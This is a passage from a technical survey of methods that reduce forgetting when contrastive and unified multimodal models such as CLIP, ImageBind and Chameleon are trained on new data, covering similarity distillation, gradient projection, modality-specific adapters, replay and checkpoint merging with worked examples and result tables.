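| On both datasets together | 16.1% | 11.7% | 30.1% | 22.5% |

(The paper gives the first figure as both 6.1% and 6.2%.) Before the Flickr30K stages, the model scored 14.7% and 10.6% on MSCOCO, so Mod-X prevented nearly all of the loss. Mod-X also improved retrieval on the new data, probably because the model trained on Flickr30K in five parts and the penalty preserved what it had learned from the earlier ones. The image encoder's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 30.1% to 32.0% with Mod-X but fell without it.

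### What current data can reveal about old data

Mod-X never sees the old pairs. It preserves similarities among new images and new captions, and these may say little about old ones.

The linear model shows what can escape the penalty. Let $D_I$ and $D_T$ be the total changes in the image and text maps. Split an old image's features into a part $x_\parallel$ that lies in the span of the new images' features and a part $x_\perp$ perpendicular to it, and split an old caption's features into $y_\parallel$ and $y_\perp$ in the same way. Plain gradient steps on new data do not change how the maps treat $x_\perp$ and $y_\perp$. If training preserves every similarity in the span of the new data, the old pair's similarity still changes by

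$$(W_I x_\perp)^\top (D_T\, y_\parallel) + (D_I\, x_\parallel)^\top (W_T\, y_\perp).$$

The first term is large when an old image looks unlike the new ones but its caption uses similar words to theirs, as with holiday photographs and chest X-rays. Suppose both maps start as the identity. An X-ray with features $(0, 1)$ and its report with features $(0.6, 0.8)$ then score 0.8. If training moves the report to $(-0.6, 0.8)$, the score is still 0.8 and the penalty is zero. An old caption with features $(1, 0)$ shares features with the report, so it moves too, to $(0.28, 0)$. Its score with its own photograph at $(1, 0)$ falls from 1 to 0.28.

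MSCOCO and Flickr30K both contain captioned everyday photographs, so they are a favourable test for Mod-X. Ni and colleagues also used Mod-X when training OpenAI's pretrained CLIP on product photographs in five stages. R@1 on MSCOCO and Flickr30K fell by 3.3 points on average, which was more than in the first experiment but much less than the drop of over 10 points from ordinary fine-tuning. On the products, Mod-X scored 3.5 to 4.2 points higher than unprotected staged training, although fine-tuning on all the products at once gained 8.8 to 9.9 points.

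Penalising changes on a small set of unrelated images can help preserve some of what the current training data don't cover. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing the Modality Gap*, trained CLIP on 11 image-classification datasets in sequence and penalised changes from the original CLIP's similarities on a reference set. The penalty covered both the rows and the columns of the similarity matrix, which matters because a softmax over a row doesn't change when a constant is added to the whole row. At the end of training, average accuracy over all 11 datasets was 87.6% with 1,000 ImageNet images as the reference set and 83.1% with the current training data. Accuracy on datasets the model had not yet trained on was 65.2% with the ImageNet images and 64.2% with the current data.

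Part of that difference may instead arise because holding similarities on the current data at their original values works directly against learning that data. Peng and colleagues do not describe replacing the rows that the original CLIP got wrong. The choice of saved model mattered less, as using the model from the previous stage instead of the original CLIP lowered final accuracy by 0.4 points.

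Mod-X alone cannot protect photo search when the team adds sound. The old model has no audio encoder, so there are no old similarities between recordings and descriptions to preserve, and the new data contain no photographs. To protect photo search with Mod-X, the team would need a reference set of captioned photographs.

### Projecting the gradient from both sides

Liu and colleagues instead remove the part of each gradient that would change old similarities. As before, $X_I$ and $X_T$ are the features of the old images and captions, $U_{\text{old}} = W_I X_I$ and $V_{\text{old}} = W_T X_T$ are their embeddings, and $G_I$ and $G_T$ are the gradients of the new loss.

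The method needs four orthogonal projectors. A projector onto a space keeps the part of a vector that lies in the space and removes the rest. $P_I$ and $P_T$ project onto the spaces spanned by the old features $X_I$ and $X_T$, and $Q_I$ and $Q_T$ project onto those spanned by the old embeddings $U_{\text{old}}$ and $V_{\text{old}}$. The corrected gradients are

$$\tilde G_T = G_T - Q_I\, G_T\, P_T, \qquad \tilde G_I = G_I - Q_T\, G_I\, P_I.$$

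The term subtracted from $G_T$ is the part of the text update that acts on features of old captions and moves their embeddings in directions where old image embeddings lie. Subtracting it is the smallest correction that preserves the old similarities to first order.

The proof takes one line for each encoder. Projecting the old captions' features onto their own span leaves them unchanged, so $P_T X_T = X_T$. For the same reason, $U_{\text{old}}^\top Q_I = U_{\text{old}}^\top$. Therefore

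$$U_{\text{old}}^\top \tilde G_T X_T = U_{\text{old}}^\top G_T X_T - U_{\text{old}}^\top Q_I\, G_T\, P_T X_T = 0,$$

and the same argument gives $X_I^\top \tilde G_I^\top V_{\text{old}} = 0$. These are the two first-order terms in the earlier expansion. What remains after one step is

$$S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}} = \eta^2\, X_I^\top \tilde G_I^\top \tilde G_T X_T.$$

If the new data contain only recordings and descriptions, training does not update the image map, so $\tilde G_I = 0$ and this last term vanishes as well. In the linear model, the old similarities then stay exactly the same, regardless of the number or size of the steps.

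If both maps change, the remaining term accumulates over steps. Let $D_I$ and $D_T$ be the total changes in the two maps over a stage in which the projectors stay fixed. Every step satisfies the two conditions above, so the total change in the old similarities is exactly $(D_I X_I)^\top (D_T X_T)$. Liu and colleagues prove a bound proportional to $\eta^2$ for a single step, but taking ten times as many steps in the same direction can make this term 100 times as large.

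The method also blocks some harmless updates, such as a shared rotation of both encoders, because it requires each first-order term to be zero separately.

### The worked update with protection

In the earlier example, an old caption has features $(1, 0)$, its own image is at $(1, 0)$, and an unrelated image is at $(0, 1)$. A new caption with features $(0.6, 0.8)$ is paired with a recording at $(0, 1)$. Without protection, one training step moves the old caption to $(1, 0.3)$ and raises the new caption's score with its recording from 0.8 to 1.30.

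The two old images span the whole plane, so $Q_I$ is the identity and the correction depends only on the old caption's input direction. Removing that direction from the update gives

$$W_T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The old caption stays at $(1, 0)$. The new caption moves to $(0.6, 1.12)$, so its score with the recording rises to 1.12. Protection reduces the gain by 36%, because the update can no longer use the feature that the two captions share.

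Now suppose the unrelated image was not in the old data. The only old image is then at $(1, 0)$, and the update moves captions only in the second coordinate, so there is nothing to remove. The new caption gets its full score of 1.30. The old caption moves to $(1, 0.3)$, but its score with its own image is still 1.

One-sided methods such as gradient projection memory would not allow this, because they keep every old output unchanged. Projecting from both sides leaves more room for learning but protects less. For example, if the team later added a photograph at $(0, 1)$ to its search, the old caption would score 0.3 with it instead of 0.

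### Why the cancellation is only approximate in practice

The spaces must be estimated from real data, in which few directions are completely unused. Liu and colleagues find them from the covariance matrix of the old features and discard directions with small eigenvalues, below 0.01 for ImageBind and 0.0001 for LanguageBind, so rare kinds of input can lose their protection. If 199 of 200 old captions have features $(1, 0)$ and one has $(0, 1)$, the second direction has an eigenvalue of 0.005. At the ImageBind threshold, the method would treat that direction as unused, and the update could freely change the unusual caption's features.

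A threshold of 0.01 can be high for a large space. If the features have length 1, the eigenvalues sum to 1, so at most 100 of ImageBind's 1,024 directions can reach it.

Rescaling embeddings to length 1 causes another error, because the proof shows that dot products are preserved, while most systems compare cosines. When the old caption's embedding moved to $(1, 0.3)$, its dot product with its own image stayed at 1, but the cosine fell to 0.96. This would not change the ranking of images for that caption, since all its scores shrink by the same factor. It could change the ranking of captions for an image, because the embeddings of different captions may lengthen by different amounts.

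The optimiser can also undo part of the correction. Liu and colleagues project the gradient and then pass it to AdamW, which rescales each entry. Suppose an old caption has features $(0.8, 0.6)$ and one row of the projected gradient is $(0.3, -0.4)$. Their dot product is zero, so a plain gradient step would not move the caption in that coordinate. Adam's first step rescales the row to a multiple of $(1, -1)$, whose dot product with the features is 0.2, so the caption moves. Projecting the optimiser's finished step instead of the gradient would avoid this. Weight decay matters much less, because with their learning rate of 0.0001 and decay of 0.001 it shrinks the weights by only one part in ten million per step.

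### Protected directions use up capacity

The space spanned by old data can only grow. In the two-dimensional example, the team would also have to protect the new caption before its next update. The features $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ together span the plane, as do the images and recording, so a third caption could not change the text map at all.

A real model leaves more room for an update. For an encoder with 1,024 dimensions, $W_T$ has about a million entries, so it can change in about a million independent directions. If the old captions' features span 500 dimensions and the old images' embeddings span another 500, projection from both sides removes 250,000 of those directions, or 24%. Protecting the inputs alone would remove 49%.

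Liu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small projected step does not raise the loss on the new data. They argue that it usually lowers the loss, because new data usually have some component outside the old space. Learning may still be slow, since that component may be small or unrelated to the differences the model needs to learn.

Raising the eigenvalue threshold frees more directions for the update but weakens protection. Peng and colleagues choose the threshold separately for each layer, so that the unprotected directions make up at most a set share of the sum of the eigenvalues. Shares of 10%, 15% and 20% gave final accuracies of 86.8%, 87.6% and 87.3% over 11 datasets, so the exact share made little difference. Setting the threshold at a fixed multiple of the smallest eigenvalue gave a lower accuracy of 83.6%.

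### How well projection works

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the 11-step sequence described earlier, in which unprotected training had a classification BWT of −5.72 on ImageBind and −15.71 on LanguageBind. Among the competing methods, CILA had the best retention. It builds on a contrastive replay method and adjusts the strength of its distillation during training.

| Pretrained model | Method | Classification accuracy | Classification BWT | R@10 | Retrieval BWT |
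|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | Projection | 52.5% | −0.02 | 40.9% | −1.07 |
| ImageBind | CILA | 50.7% | −3.20 | 38.3% | −1.28 |
| LanguageBind | Projection | 64.1% | −0.09 | 42.4% | −3.00 |
| LanguageBind | CILA | 59.3% | −2.63 | 40.5% | −1.09 |

Projection nearly eliminated forgetting in classification but not in retrieval. The experiment does not show which approximation is responsible for the remaining forgetting. Held-out test inputs may also contain features that were absent from the training inputs, and projection does not protect those features.

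On LanguageBind, CILA forgot less than projection in retrieval but ended with lower recall, because final recall also depends on how much a model learns. The final recall and forgetting scores imply that projection scored almost four points higher than CILA just after learning each dataset. A team that mainly wants to protect an existing search system might still prefer CILA.

Another test resembles adding sound to an image search. Liu and colleagues trained on text and video first, then on three sets of text and audio. Without projection, the text-video score ended at 85.3, down from a best of 87.7. The video layer does not change during text-audio steps, so the drop must have come from changes to the text layer. The linear theory predicts exact preservation in this case, and with projection the score was 87.9. The score on the first text-audio dataset fell more, from 49.3 to 41.0 without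 projection and to 47.5 with it. The results have no error bars, and there was no control that continued training on video, but the pattern fits the theory.

Projection preserves wrong relations along with right ones. When Liu and colleagues mismatched half of the training pairs, final classification accuracy fell to 19.8%, although BWT was only −4.3. With strong random noise in the features, accuracy stayed higher, at 37.3%, but BWT fell to −11.3, so the protection itself had become much weaker.

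### Holding the modality gap steady

A simpler approach is to stop training when the modality gap starts to change. MG-CLIP, a method from Huang and colleagues, detects this change from the late fall in similarity to wrong class names. While training on the first task, it records the average of this similarity after each epoch. It finds the last epoch at which the average is within 10% of its original value, then trains on every later task for that many epochs, with a minimum of one.

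Stopping early limits what the model can learn, so MG-CLIP adds a second classifier that uses only image embeddings. The final prediction combines this classifier's output with the usual comparison to class names. On ImageNet-100, final accuracy was 72.7% with 10 epochs per task, 76.9% with the stopping rule, and 78.4% with both the stopping rule and the second classifier. CLIP without further training scored 75.4%.

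The method also preserved accuracy on other datasets. After training on CIFAR-100, the model correctly classified 85.7% of food photographs, 88.2% of pets and 67.3% of ImageNet images, slightly more than the original CLIP in each case. But the second classifier cannot improve text search, because it does not use text embeddings.

The rule does not control the gap after the first task. By the end of ImageNet-100, similarity to wrong class names had fallen 12%, from 0.172 to 0.152. The ablation also does not show whether the benefit comes from monitoring the gap or from training for fewer epochs. A comparison with a small fixed number of epochs would test this.

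Peng and colleagues constrain the weights directly by training only the feed-forward layers of CLIP's image encoder and using a projection to remove the part of each update that responds to old inputs. If the projection were exact in every layer, the network's output for recorded old inputs would not change, because each trained layer would receive its old input and give its old output. CLIP's layers have few eigenvalues of exactly zero, so some change gets through, and later layers then receive inputs that their projections were not built for. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee invariance of the complete network.

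They combine this projection with the ImageNet reference set described above. The table shows what each part contributes.

| Training | Accuracy on datasets not yet learned | Final accuracy on all 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.4% | 65.3% |
| Reference set only | 64.0% | 80.7% |
| Projection only | 61.3% | 86.5% |
| Both | 65.2% | 87.6% |

Projection mainly preserves what the model learned from earlier datasets in the current sequence, because it records only their inputs. The reference set mainly preserves what CLIP learned before the sequence began. A team starting from a downloaded model needs both kinds of protection equally.

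Peng and colleagues measure the gap as 1 minus the average similarity of matching pairs. On four datasets, their method had the steadiest gap and the best-preserved scores. Two competing methods did well on unseen classification datasets but lost recall on MSCOCO and Flickr30K, so classification tests alone would have missed the damage to retrieval. A steady gap is correlated with good retention but may not cause it, because a method that changes the model less would tend to produce both. The average can also stay steady while rankings change, as in the earlier example of two captions swapping places.

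### A penalty on image-encoder drift

*ProCLIP* (2025) makes a larger change by replacing CLIP's text encoder with a language model that can handle longer texts and more languages. In the first stage of training, the image encoder stays fixed while a small adapter learns to turn the language model's embeddings into close copies of CLIP's text embeddings. In the second stage, contrastive training updates both the image encoder and the adapter, with a penalty on drift.

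Let $v_i$ be the current embedding of image $i$, $v_i^*$ the embedding from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, and $d$ the distance between two embeddings. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_i \lVert v_i^* - v_i \rVert + \sum_{i<j} \big|\, d(v_i^*, v_j^*) - d(v_i, v_j) \,\big|.$$

The first sum penalizes each image's movement, and the second penalizes changes in the distances between images. After every step, the copy's weights become $\alpha$ times their old values plus $1-\alpha$ times the current encoder's.

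Because the copy follows the encoder, this penalty slows drift but does not limit how far the encoder can eventually move. If $\alpha$ were 0.999 and the encoder moved steadily by one unit per step, the copy would settle 999 units behind. After 10,000 steps, the penalty would therefore reflect a distance of only 999 units, although the encoder had moved 10,000. With a copy fixed at the original weights, the penalty would reflect the full distance, but it would still not be a hard limit.

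The table compares ProCLIP with LLM2CLIP, a similar method without the first stage or the penalty. Both used the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP and 30 million image-text pairs. The first row repeats the results Huang and colleagues reported for the original CLIP of that size, possibly with different prompts.

| Model | Food | Pets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 85.1% | 87.6% | 64.4% |
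| LLM2CLIP | 64.4% | 45.9% | 49.7% |
| ProCLIP | 81.0% | 70.2% | 59.2% |

ProCLIP avoided much of the loss, but a large part of it remained on pets. Its advantage in retrieval was much smaller. Average R@1 was 0.6 points higher from image to text and 1.2 points higher from text to image. These comparisons change both the first stage and the penalty, so they do not show how much the penalty contributes.

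### Replaying old pairs

A team that still has some old pairs can include them in later training, which is called replay. The old pairs then contribute to the gradient, including through relations that cannot be learned from the new data. Ni and colleagues combined replay with Mod-X. They saved 1,000 MSCOCO pairs before the Flickr30K stages and added some new pairs after each stage.

| Training | MSCOCO, image to text | MSCOCO, text to image | Flickr30K, image to text | Flickr30K, text to image |
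|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mod-X | 14.5% | 10.1% | 27.9% | 20.2% |
| Mod-X with 3,000 stored pairs | 15.0% | 10.8% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| Mod-X with 5,000 stored pairs | 15.3% | 11.0% | 29.1% | 21.7% |

Adding replay to Mod-X closed part of the remaining gap to joint training, and MSCOCO retrieval ended slightly above its level before the Flickr30K stages. Replay worked less well without Mod-X. Ni and colleagues also tested dark experience replay (DER), which stores the model's old outputs alongside the examples and penalises changes to those outputs. With 3,000 stored examples, DER performed far worse than Mod-X alone.

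Liu and colleagues compared projection with three replay methods, each limited to 256 stored items. Gradient episodic memory (GEM) uses stored examples to detect and correct updates that would raise the loss on an earlier task. DER++ extends DER by also training on the correct matches for stored examples.

| Method | ImageBind accuracy | ImageBind R@10 | LanguageBind accuracy | LanguageBind R@10 |
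|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 41.0% | 37.4% | 60.2% | 41.2% |
| DER | 47.3% | 38.6% | 52.6% | 36.1% |
| DER++ | 47.4% | 38.7% | 55.9% | 36.5% |
| Projection | 52.5% | 40.9% | 64.1% | 42.4% |

DER had almost no effect, scoring within a point of unprotected training on both models. GEM helped LanguageBind a great deal but lowered ImageBind's accuracy by six points. These results are little evidence of how replay would perform with a reasonable number of stored pairs. One dataset alone has over 47,000 training examples, so 256 pairs cannot represent the whole sequence. An informative comparison would increase the number of stored pairs until replay matched projection.

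Replay was also slow in this setting. Training on one dataset took about 32 to 34 seconds without protection, 34 to 37 seconds with projection and over 540 seconds with DER.

### What each method has to store

| Method | What it keeps from earlier training |
|---|---|
| Mod-X | A copy of the previous model |
| Projection from both sides | Two covariance matrices per modality, about 4 MiB each for ImageBind |
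| Projection with a reference set | 462 MiB of layer statistics, the original CLIP and 1,000 captioned images |
| MG-CLIP | The number of epochs and the image classifier's weights for old classes |
| ProCLIP | CLIP's text encoder for the first stage and a moving copy of the image encoder for the second |
| Replay | Old pairs, and for DER the model's old outputs |

Covariance matrices stay the same size however many datasets the team adds, and they do not contain individual photographs or captions. This makes projection attractive when a licence requires the team to delete old data. But the team must compute the matrices before deleting the data, because it cannot recover them from the model's weights.

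Liu and colleagues start with empty matrices, so nothing preserves the alignment from pretraining during their first update. For the photo search, the team should first run its own photographs and a sample of past queries through the model and build the projectors from those. The new batches contain only sound and text, so the image directions must come from the photographs. If the past queries cover too few subjects, the update can still move the text embeddings for other subjects.

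## Separate weights for each modality, and merging checkpoints

Penalties and projections restrict how training can change the weights that all modalities share. A developer can instead give each modality its own trainable weights inside a shared transformer, as the gated adapters for audio do. A developer can also train the model without restrictions, then merge it with a checkpoint that has forgotten less.

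### Separate adapters for text and images

Wei, Munir and Marculescu (2025), in *Mitigating Intra- and Inter-modal Forgetting in Continual Learning of Unified Multimodal Models*, freeze a unified model's original weights and add different LoRA adapters for text and image tokens. They call the method Modality-Decoupled Experts (MoDE). Leaving out a constant scaling factor, a layer turns a token's features $x$ into

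$$h = \begin{cases} W_0x + \sum_{j} g_j(x)\,B_jA_jx & \text{for a text token,} \\ W_0x + B_{\text{img}}A_{\text{img}}x & \text{for an image token.} \end{cases}$$

Text tokens have four adapters, called experts. A small router computes the weights $g_j(x)$, which sum to 1, so the experts can specialise in different tasks. Image tokens have a single adapter.

Researchers give each modality separate weights to reduce gradient conflict. Wei and colleagues prove that a training step on text has no first-order effect on the image loss if the gradient of that loss with respect to the text adapters is zero.

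That condition does not hold exactly in MoDE. When the model generates an image, the image tokens attend to the prompt, whose tokens pass through the text adapters. The loss on text answers also trains the image adapter, because the model has to read the image to answer. Modalities with separate adapters can therefore still interfere with each other through attention. The gated audio adapters prevent this by staying off for every token of an old input.

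Because question answering changes the image adapter, it could damage image generation. MoDE limits this with distillation on a small set of reference images. The original and current models each predict the next image token, and the loss for the image adapter is

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i^{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_i^{\text{new}}\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.3,\ \tau = 2.$$

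The temperature $\tau$ works as in the contrastive loss, and a value of 2 gives less likely tokens more influence. The text adapters train on $L_{\text{answers}}$ alone.

Wei and colleagues trained Chameleon on four question-answering datasets and ImageNet classification, one after another. In the table, prompt match is the CLIP similarity between a generated picture and its prompt. FID is a distance between generated and real pictures, so lower is better. Accuracy is the final average over the five tasks.

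| Training | Prompt match | FID | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.259 | 52.1 | 22.5% |
| One shared adapter | 0.216 | 56.1 | 28.4% |
| One shared adapter, with distillation | 0.248 | 52.8 | 30.8% |
| Shared experts | 0.225 | 65.2 | 33.0% |
| Shared experts, with distillation | 0.256 | 53.0 | 30.1% |
| MoDE without distillation | 0.236 | 54.6 | 33.1% |
| MoDE | 0.246 | 53.7 | 33.5% |
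| MoDE's text experts only | 0.258 | 51.3 | 33.0% |

Distillation protected image generation even when text and images shared experts, but in that setup it lowered accuracy by three points, a drop that MoDE avoided. Small differences between MoDE and the shared adapters with distillation mean little, because the results for the latter come from single runs.

The last row weakens the case for the full method. Without any image adapter, the model generated better pictures than with MoDE and lost only 0.4 points of accuracy. Distillation in MoDE therefore mostly repairs damage that the image adapter causes. The result also suggests that the route through the prompt does little harm in practice.

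MoDE also preserved Chameleon's image understanding when the model was trained on image generation. With ordinary LoRA training, accuracy fell from 23.5% to 12.3% on TextVQA, which asks about text in pictures, and from 16.5% to zero on ImageNet. With MoDE, both scores stayed within 0.1 points of the original, helped by distillation on question-answering data.

Tasks with the same kind of output still interfered. MoDE's ImageNet accuracy reached 80.7% but fell to 14.7% by the end, below the original model's. Training a separate model for each task gave an average accuracy of 57.3%, compared with 33.5% for MoDE. On Janus-Pro, MoDE had a final accuracy of 53.0%, compared with 43.2% for the best competing method, but those tests covered only understanding.

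### Which parts to separate

Zhang and Tang divide the weights by task rather than by token type. Their method, UniDecouple, keeps Janus-Pro's attention layers shared and replaces each feed-forward layer with five experts: two for understanding, two for generation and one that processes every token. One router chooses a group for each token, and a second chooses expert $i$ within that group. The output is

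$$h = q_i(x)\,E_i(x) + 0.2\,E_{\text{shared}}(x),$$

where $q_i(x)$ is the probability that the second router gives the chosen expert. Training encourages the first router to follow the task label but does not force it to. About 24% of its choices go to the other task's group.

The table compares versions on MMMU and on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours and positions.

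| Version | MMMU | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Janus-Pro | 36.3 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary LoRA on the same data | 37.4 | 0.74 |
| Separate attention and feed-forward layers, chosen by task | 35.7 | 0.69 |
| Separate feed-forward layers, chosen by task | 36.9 | 0.73 |
| The same with a shared expert | 37.2 | 0.74 |
| Learned routing without a shared expert | 37.6 | 0.73 |
| UniDecouple | 41.7 | 0.76 |

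Zhang and Tang conclude that separating only the feed-forward layers works better than also separating attention. But in their experiments, no version that assigned weights strictly by task did better than ordinary LoRA.

Most of the gain on MMMU appears only when learned routing and the shared expert are combined. It also depends on training the task experts separately first, since training everything in a single stage gave a score of 36.5. It is unclear why removing any one of these parts eliminates most of the gain. UniDecouple also stores 2.8 billion parameters, compared with Janus-Pro's 1.5 billion, although both use about the same number per token. The final stage trains on both tasks together, so the experiment measures competition between the tasks more than forgetting.

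*Uni-X* gives text and images separate weights in the first and last layers, because it finds the strongest gradient conflict there. In a 28-layer model, the first nine and last five layers are separate, and the middle 14 are shared. Tokens in the separate layers attend only to their own modality, so text and images exchange information only in the shared layers.

The researchers trained several designs on the same 28 billion tokens, starting from one text model. All scores are out of 100.

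| Design | MMLU | GenEval | MMBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 50.0 | 33.6 | 30.3 | 38.0 |
| Separate transformers, adapted from BAGEL | 48.0 | 26.0 | 30.0 | 34.6 |
| Separate feed-forward layers | 50.3 | 42.8 | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| Uni-X | 50.1 | 43.3 | 31.5 | 41.6 |

Compared with sharing all weights, separating some of them by modality improved image generation but made almost no difference to MMLU, so it did not preserve text knowledge better. Separating all the weights gave worse results than sharing them.

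Uni-X's lead over separate feed-forward layers is too small to show that depth is the right way to divide a model. The results were also very sensitive to the division, and the GenEval score dropped from 43.3 to 25.1 when the model had 11 separate layers at the start and three at the end instead of nine and five. The best score among seven divisions may partly reflect chance.

### Whether separation blocks useful transfer

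The main argument for separate weights is that Wang and colleagues, studying four unified models, found less interference between modalities in the models that shared less. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Symbiotic-MoE* that full separation creates a "split-brain" model, in which training on image generation can't improve understanding because it never updates the weights used for understanding.

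Liu and colleagues started with Hunyuan-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model that understands images but doesn't generate them. Each expert layer has 128 experts, from which a router selects a few per token, plus shared experts that process every token. They assigned the 96 experts most active on text and image understanding to those tasks, gave the other 32 to image generation, and kept the shared experts.

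The shared experts can allow useful transfer between understanding and generation, but they can also allow interference, so the method limits how fast training on image generation can change them. For the first 500 steps, image-generation tokens pass through the shared experts without sending gradients back to them. After that, the method multiplies those gradients by 0.1. The understanding and shared experts also have a learning rate 100 times lower than that of the generation experts.

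The table shows scores on MMLU and OCRBench, which tests reading text in images. The trained models all ran for 100,000 steps.

| Model | MMLU | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.7% | 845 |
| Experts divided, before training | 60.1% | 807 |
| Trained on understanding only | 40.5% | 662 |
| All experts shared, with image generation | 30.8% | 571 |
| Experts divided, shared experts removed | 39.2% | 583 |
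| Symbiotic-MoE | 50.7% | 768 |

Liu and colleagues say that image generation boosts understanding, because Symbiotic-MoE beat the model trained without generation. But Symbiotic-MoE still scored 19 points lower on MMLU than the original model. About half of that loss came from dividing the experts, before any training. Generation may have reduced the damage from further training, but the final model was still worse at understanding than the original.

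The comparison with full separation does not fairly test transfer. The separated model lacks the shared experts, and removing them from the original model without any training cut MMLU from 69.7% to 46.0%. The separated model's low score may therefore come from losing these trained experts. A better comparison would give each modality its own copy of the shared experts and use the same learning rates for both designs.

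Comparing the same architecture with and without image generation is more informative. OCRBench peaked at 820 with generation and 790 without it, which is evidence that generation helps the model read text in images. The evidence that it helps general knowledge is weaker. MMLU without generation fell from 60% to 52%, which is slightly above Symbiotic-MoE's score in the table, though the two results may come from different stages of training.

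Some of the forgetting also came from too high a learning rate rather than from competition between modalities. When Liu and colleagues trained only on understanding but used the generation experts' higher learning rate, scores collapsed immediately. A team that sees old abilities disappear after adding image generation should therefore try a lower learning rate before redesigning the model.

### Projecting the new gradient in shared experts

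The same researchers propose a middle course in Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Rosetta*. Rosetta shares attention, gives text, image understanding and image generation separate groups of experts, and adds one expert for all tokens. To protect the shared expert, it removes the part of a new task's gradient that conflicts with the optimiser's momentum $m$, a running average of past gradients:

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top m}{\lVert m\rVert^2}\,m \qquad \text{if } g^\top m < 0.$$

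Suppose the momentum is $m = (1,-2)$ and the new gradient is $(1,2)$. Their dot product is −3, so the rule adds $0.6\,m$ to the gradient and gives $(1.6, 0.8)$, which is perpendicular to $m$. If the dot product is positive, the rule leaves the gradient unchanged, so it doesn't block updates that help both tasks. The optimiser already stores the momentum, so the method needs no extra memory for an old task's gradient.

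Liu and colleagues built Rosetta from a 0.6-billion-parameter text model and trained it on text, then image understanding, then image generation. The last stage slightly lowered scores on two text benchmarks, MMLU (from 51.6% to 49.2%) and the science test ARC-Challenge (from 67.3% to 62.9%). It raised the score on one image-understanding benchmark, POPE, from 78.1% to 80.1%.

Two alternatives did far worse on text. A model with one common pool of experts ended at 26.3% on MMLU, and a model with separate attention and experts for generation ended at 27.1%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and both models scored zero on a coding test. Their text loss diverged during training, although 15% of the samples were still text. Such a complete failure suggests unstable training, so it is weak evidence that separation prevents useful transfer. BAGEL, which inspired the separated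 model, did not show this damage in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Momentum also retains information about past gradients only briefly. With a common decay rate of 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago has 35% of the weight of the newest one. In an ordinary optimiser, momentum also includes gradients from image generation, which made up 60% of the samples in the last stage. Rosetta kept training on text and image understanding, so its momentum still contained information about them. If a team no longer has the old data, that information soon disappears, and the projection protects whatever the model has been learning most recently.

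### Fitting a merge on stored examples

AlphaWiSE, the merging method from Jain and colleagues, combines two versions of AudioCLIP trained on the same sequence of sound classes. One uses ordinary sequential training, and the other uses a method that limits forgetting. For each block of weights $p$, the merged model has

$$\theta_p = \alpha_p\,\theta_p^{\text{seq}} + (1-\alpha_p)\,\theta_p^{\text{stable}}, \qquad \alpha_p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_p}}.$$

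Both checkpoints stay fixed while training adjusts only the 499 values of $\beta_p$ to lower the contrastive loss $L$, whose gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_p} = \alpha_p(1-\alpha_p)\,\big\langle \nabla_{\theta_p}L,\ \theta_p^{\text{seq}}-\theta_p^{\text{stable}}\big\rangle.$$

A descent step therefore moves each block towards whichever checkpoint lowers the loss. This step uses 840 stored examples from earlier phases plus a sample from the current one. The finished model is as large and as fast as either original, but the team has to train two models to get it.

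The table shows average R@1 when the second checkpoint was trained with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier data.

| Model | Sound to text | Image to sound | Image to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 23.8% | 40.4% | 24.7% |
| EWC | 29.0% | 40.7% | 20.6% |
| Equal blend | 22.7% | 35.7% | 23.3% |
| AlphaWiSE | 30.3% | 42.2% | 23.1% |

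AlphaWiSE beat both checkpoints in the two kinds of search that involve sound, but ordinary sequential training did better in image-to-text search. AlphaWiSE beat the better of its two checkpoints in 13 of 18 averages, one for each combination of three choices of the second checkpoint, three kinds of search and two measures.

The equal blend did worse than both checkpoints in the searches involving sound. After the last phase, its loss on the fitting data was 3.66, compared with 0.69 for EWC alone. Fitting one coefficient for the whole model lowered the loss only to 3.49. With 40 coefficients, one per layer or similar group, the loss fell to 0.89, and retrieval was about as good as with 499. Fitting a coefficient for every weight lowered the loss to 0.49 but made R@1 slightly worse, a sign of overfitting to the stored examples.

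Merging did not always reduce forgetting. When the sequential model was merged with an EWC checkpoint, backward transfer from sound to text improved from −23.6 to −16.4 points. With a checkpoint from Learning without Forgetting, a distillation method, backward transfer from image to text worsened from −0.7 to −6.1 points. That checkpoint had lost very little before merging, and adding the sequential model reintroduced some forgetting.

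A merged model also produces new embeddings, so it may not match a stored photo index.

### Why a merged model may need realignment

Merging checkpoints can leave parts of a model misaligned with each other. Suppose two checkpoints both retrieve perfectly, but the second's image and caption embeddings are both rotated by 60° relative to the first's. If a merge takes the image encoder from the first and the text encoder from the second, the captions will be 60° out of alignment with their images.

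*Merge then Realign* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in language models that accept several kinds of media. Each modality has a frozen encoder and its own connector to the shared language model. When the language model learns a new modality, it can forget old knowledge, and it can also drift away from old connectors that have not changed. The paper calls this drift misalignment.

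Their method, MERA, first trains the language model and a new connector on modality $i$. It then averages only the language model with its previous version:

$$\theta_i = \frac{i-1}{i}\,\theta_{i-1} + \frac{1}{i}\,\theta_i^{\text{trained}} = \theta_{i-1} + \frac{1}{i}\big(\theta_i^{\text{trained}}-\theta_{i-1}\big).$$

The second form shows that the merge keeps 1/2 of the language model's update for the second modality, 1/3 for the third and 1/4 for the fourth. This limits forgetting, but the new connector was trained alongside the full update and now runs with only part of it.

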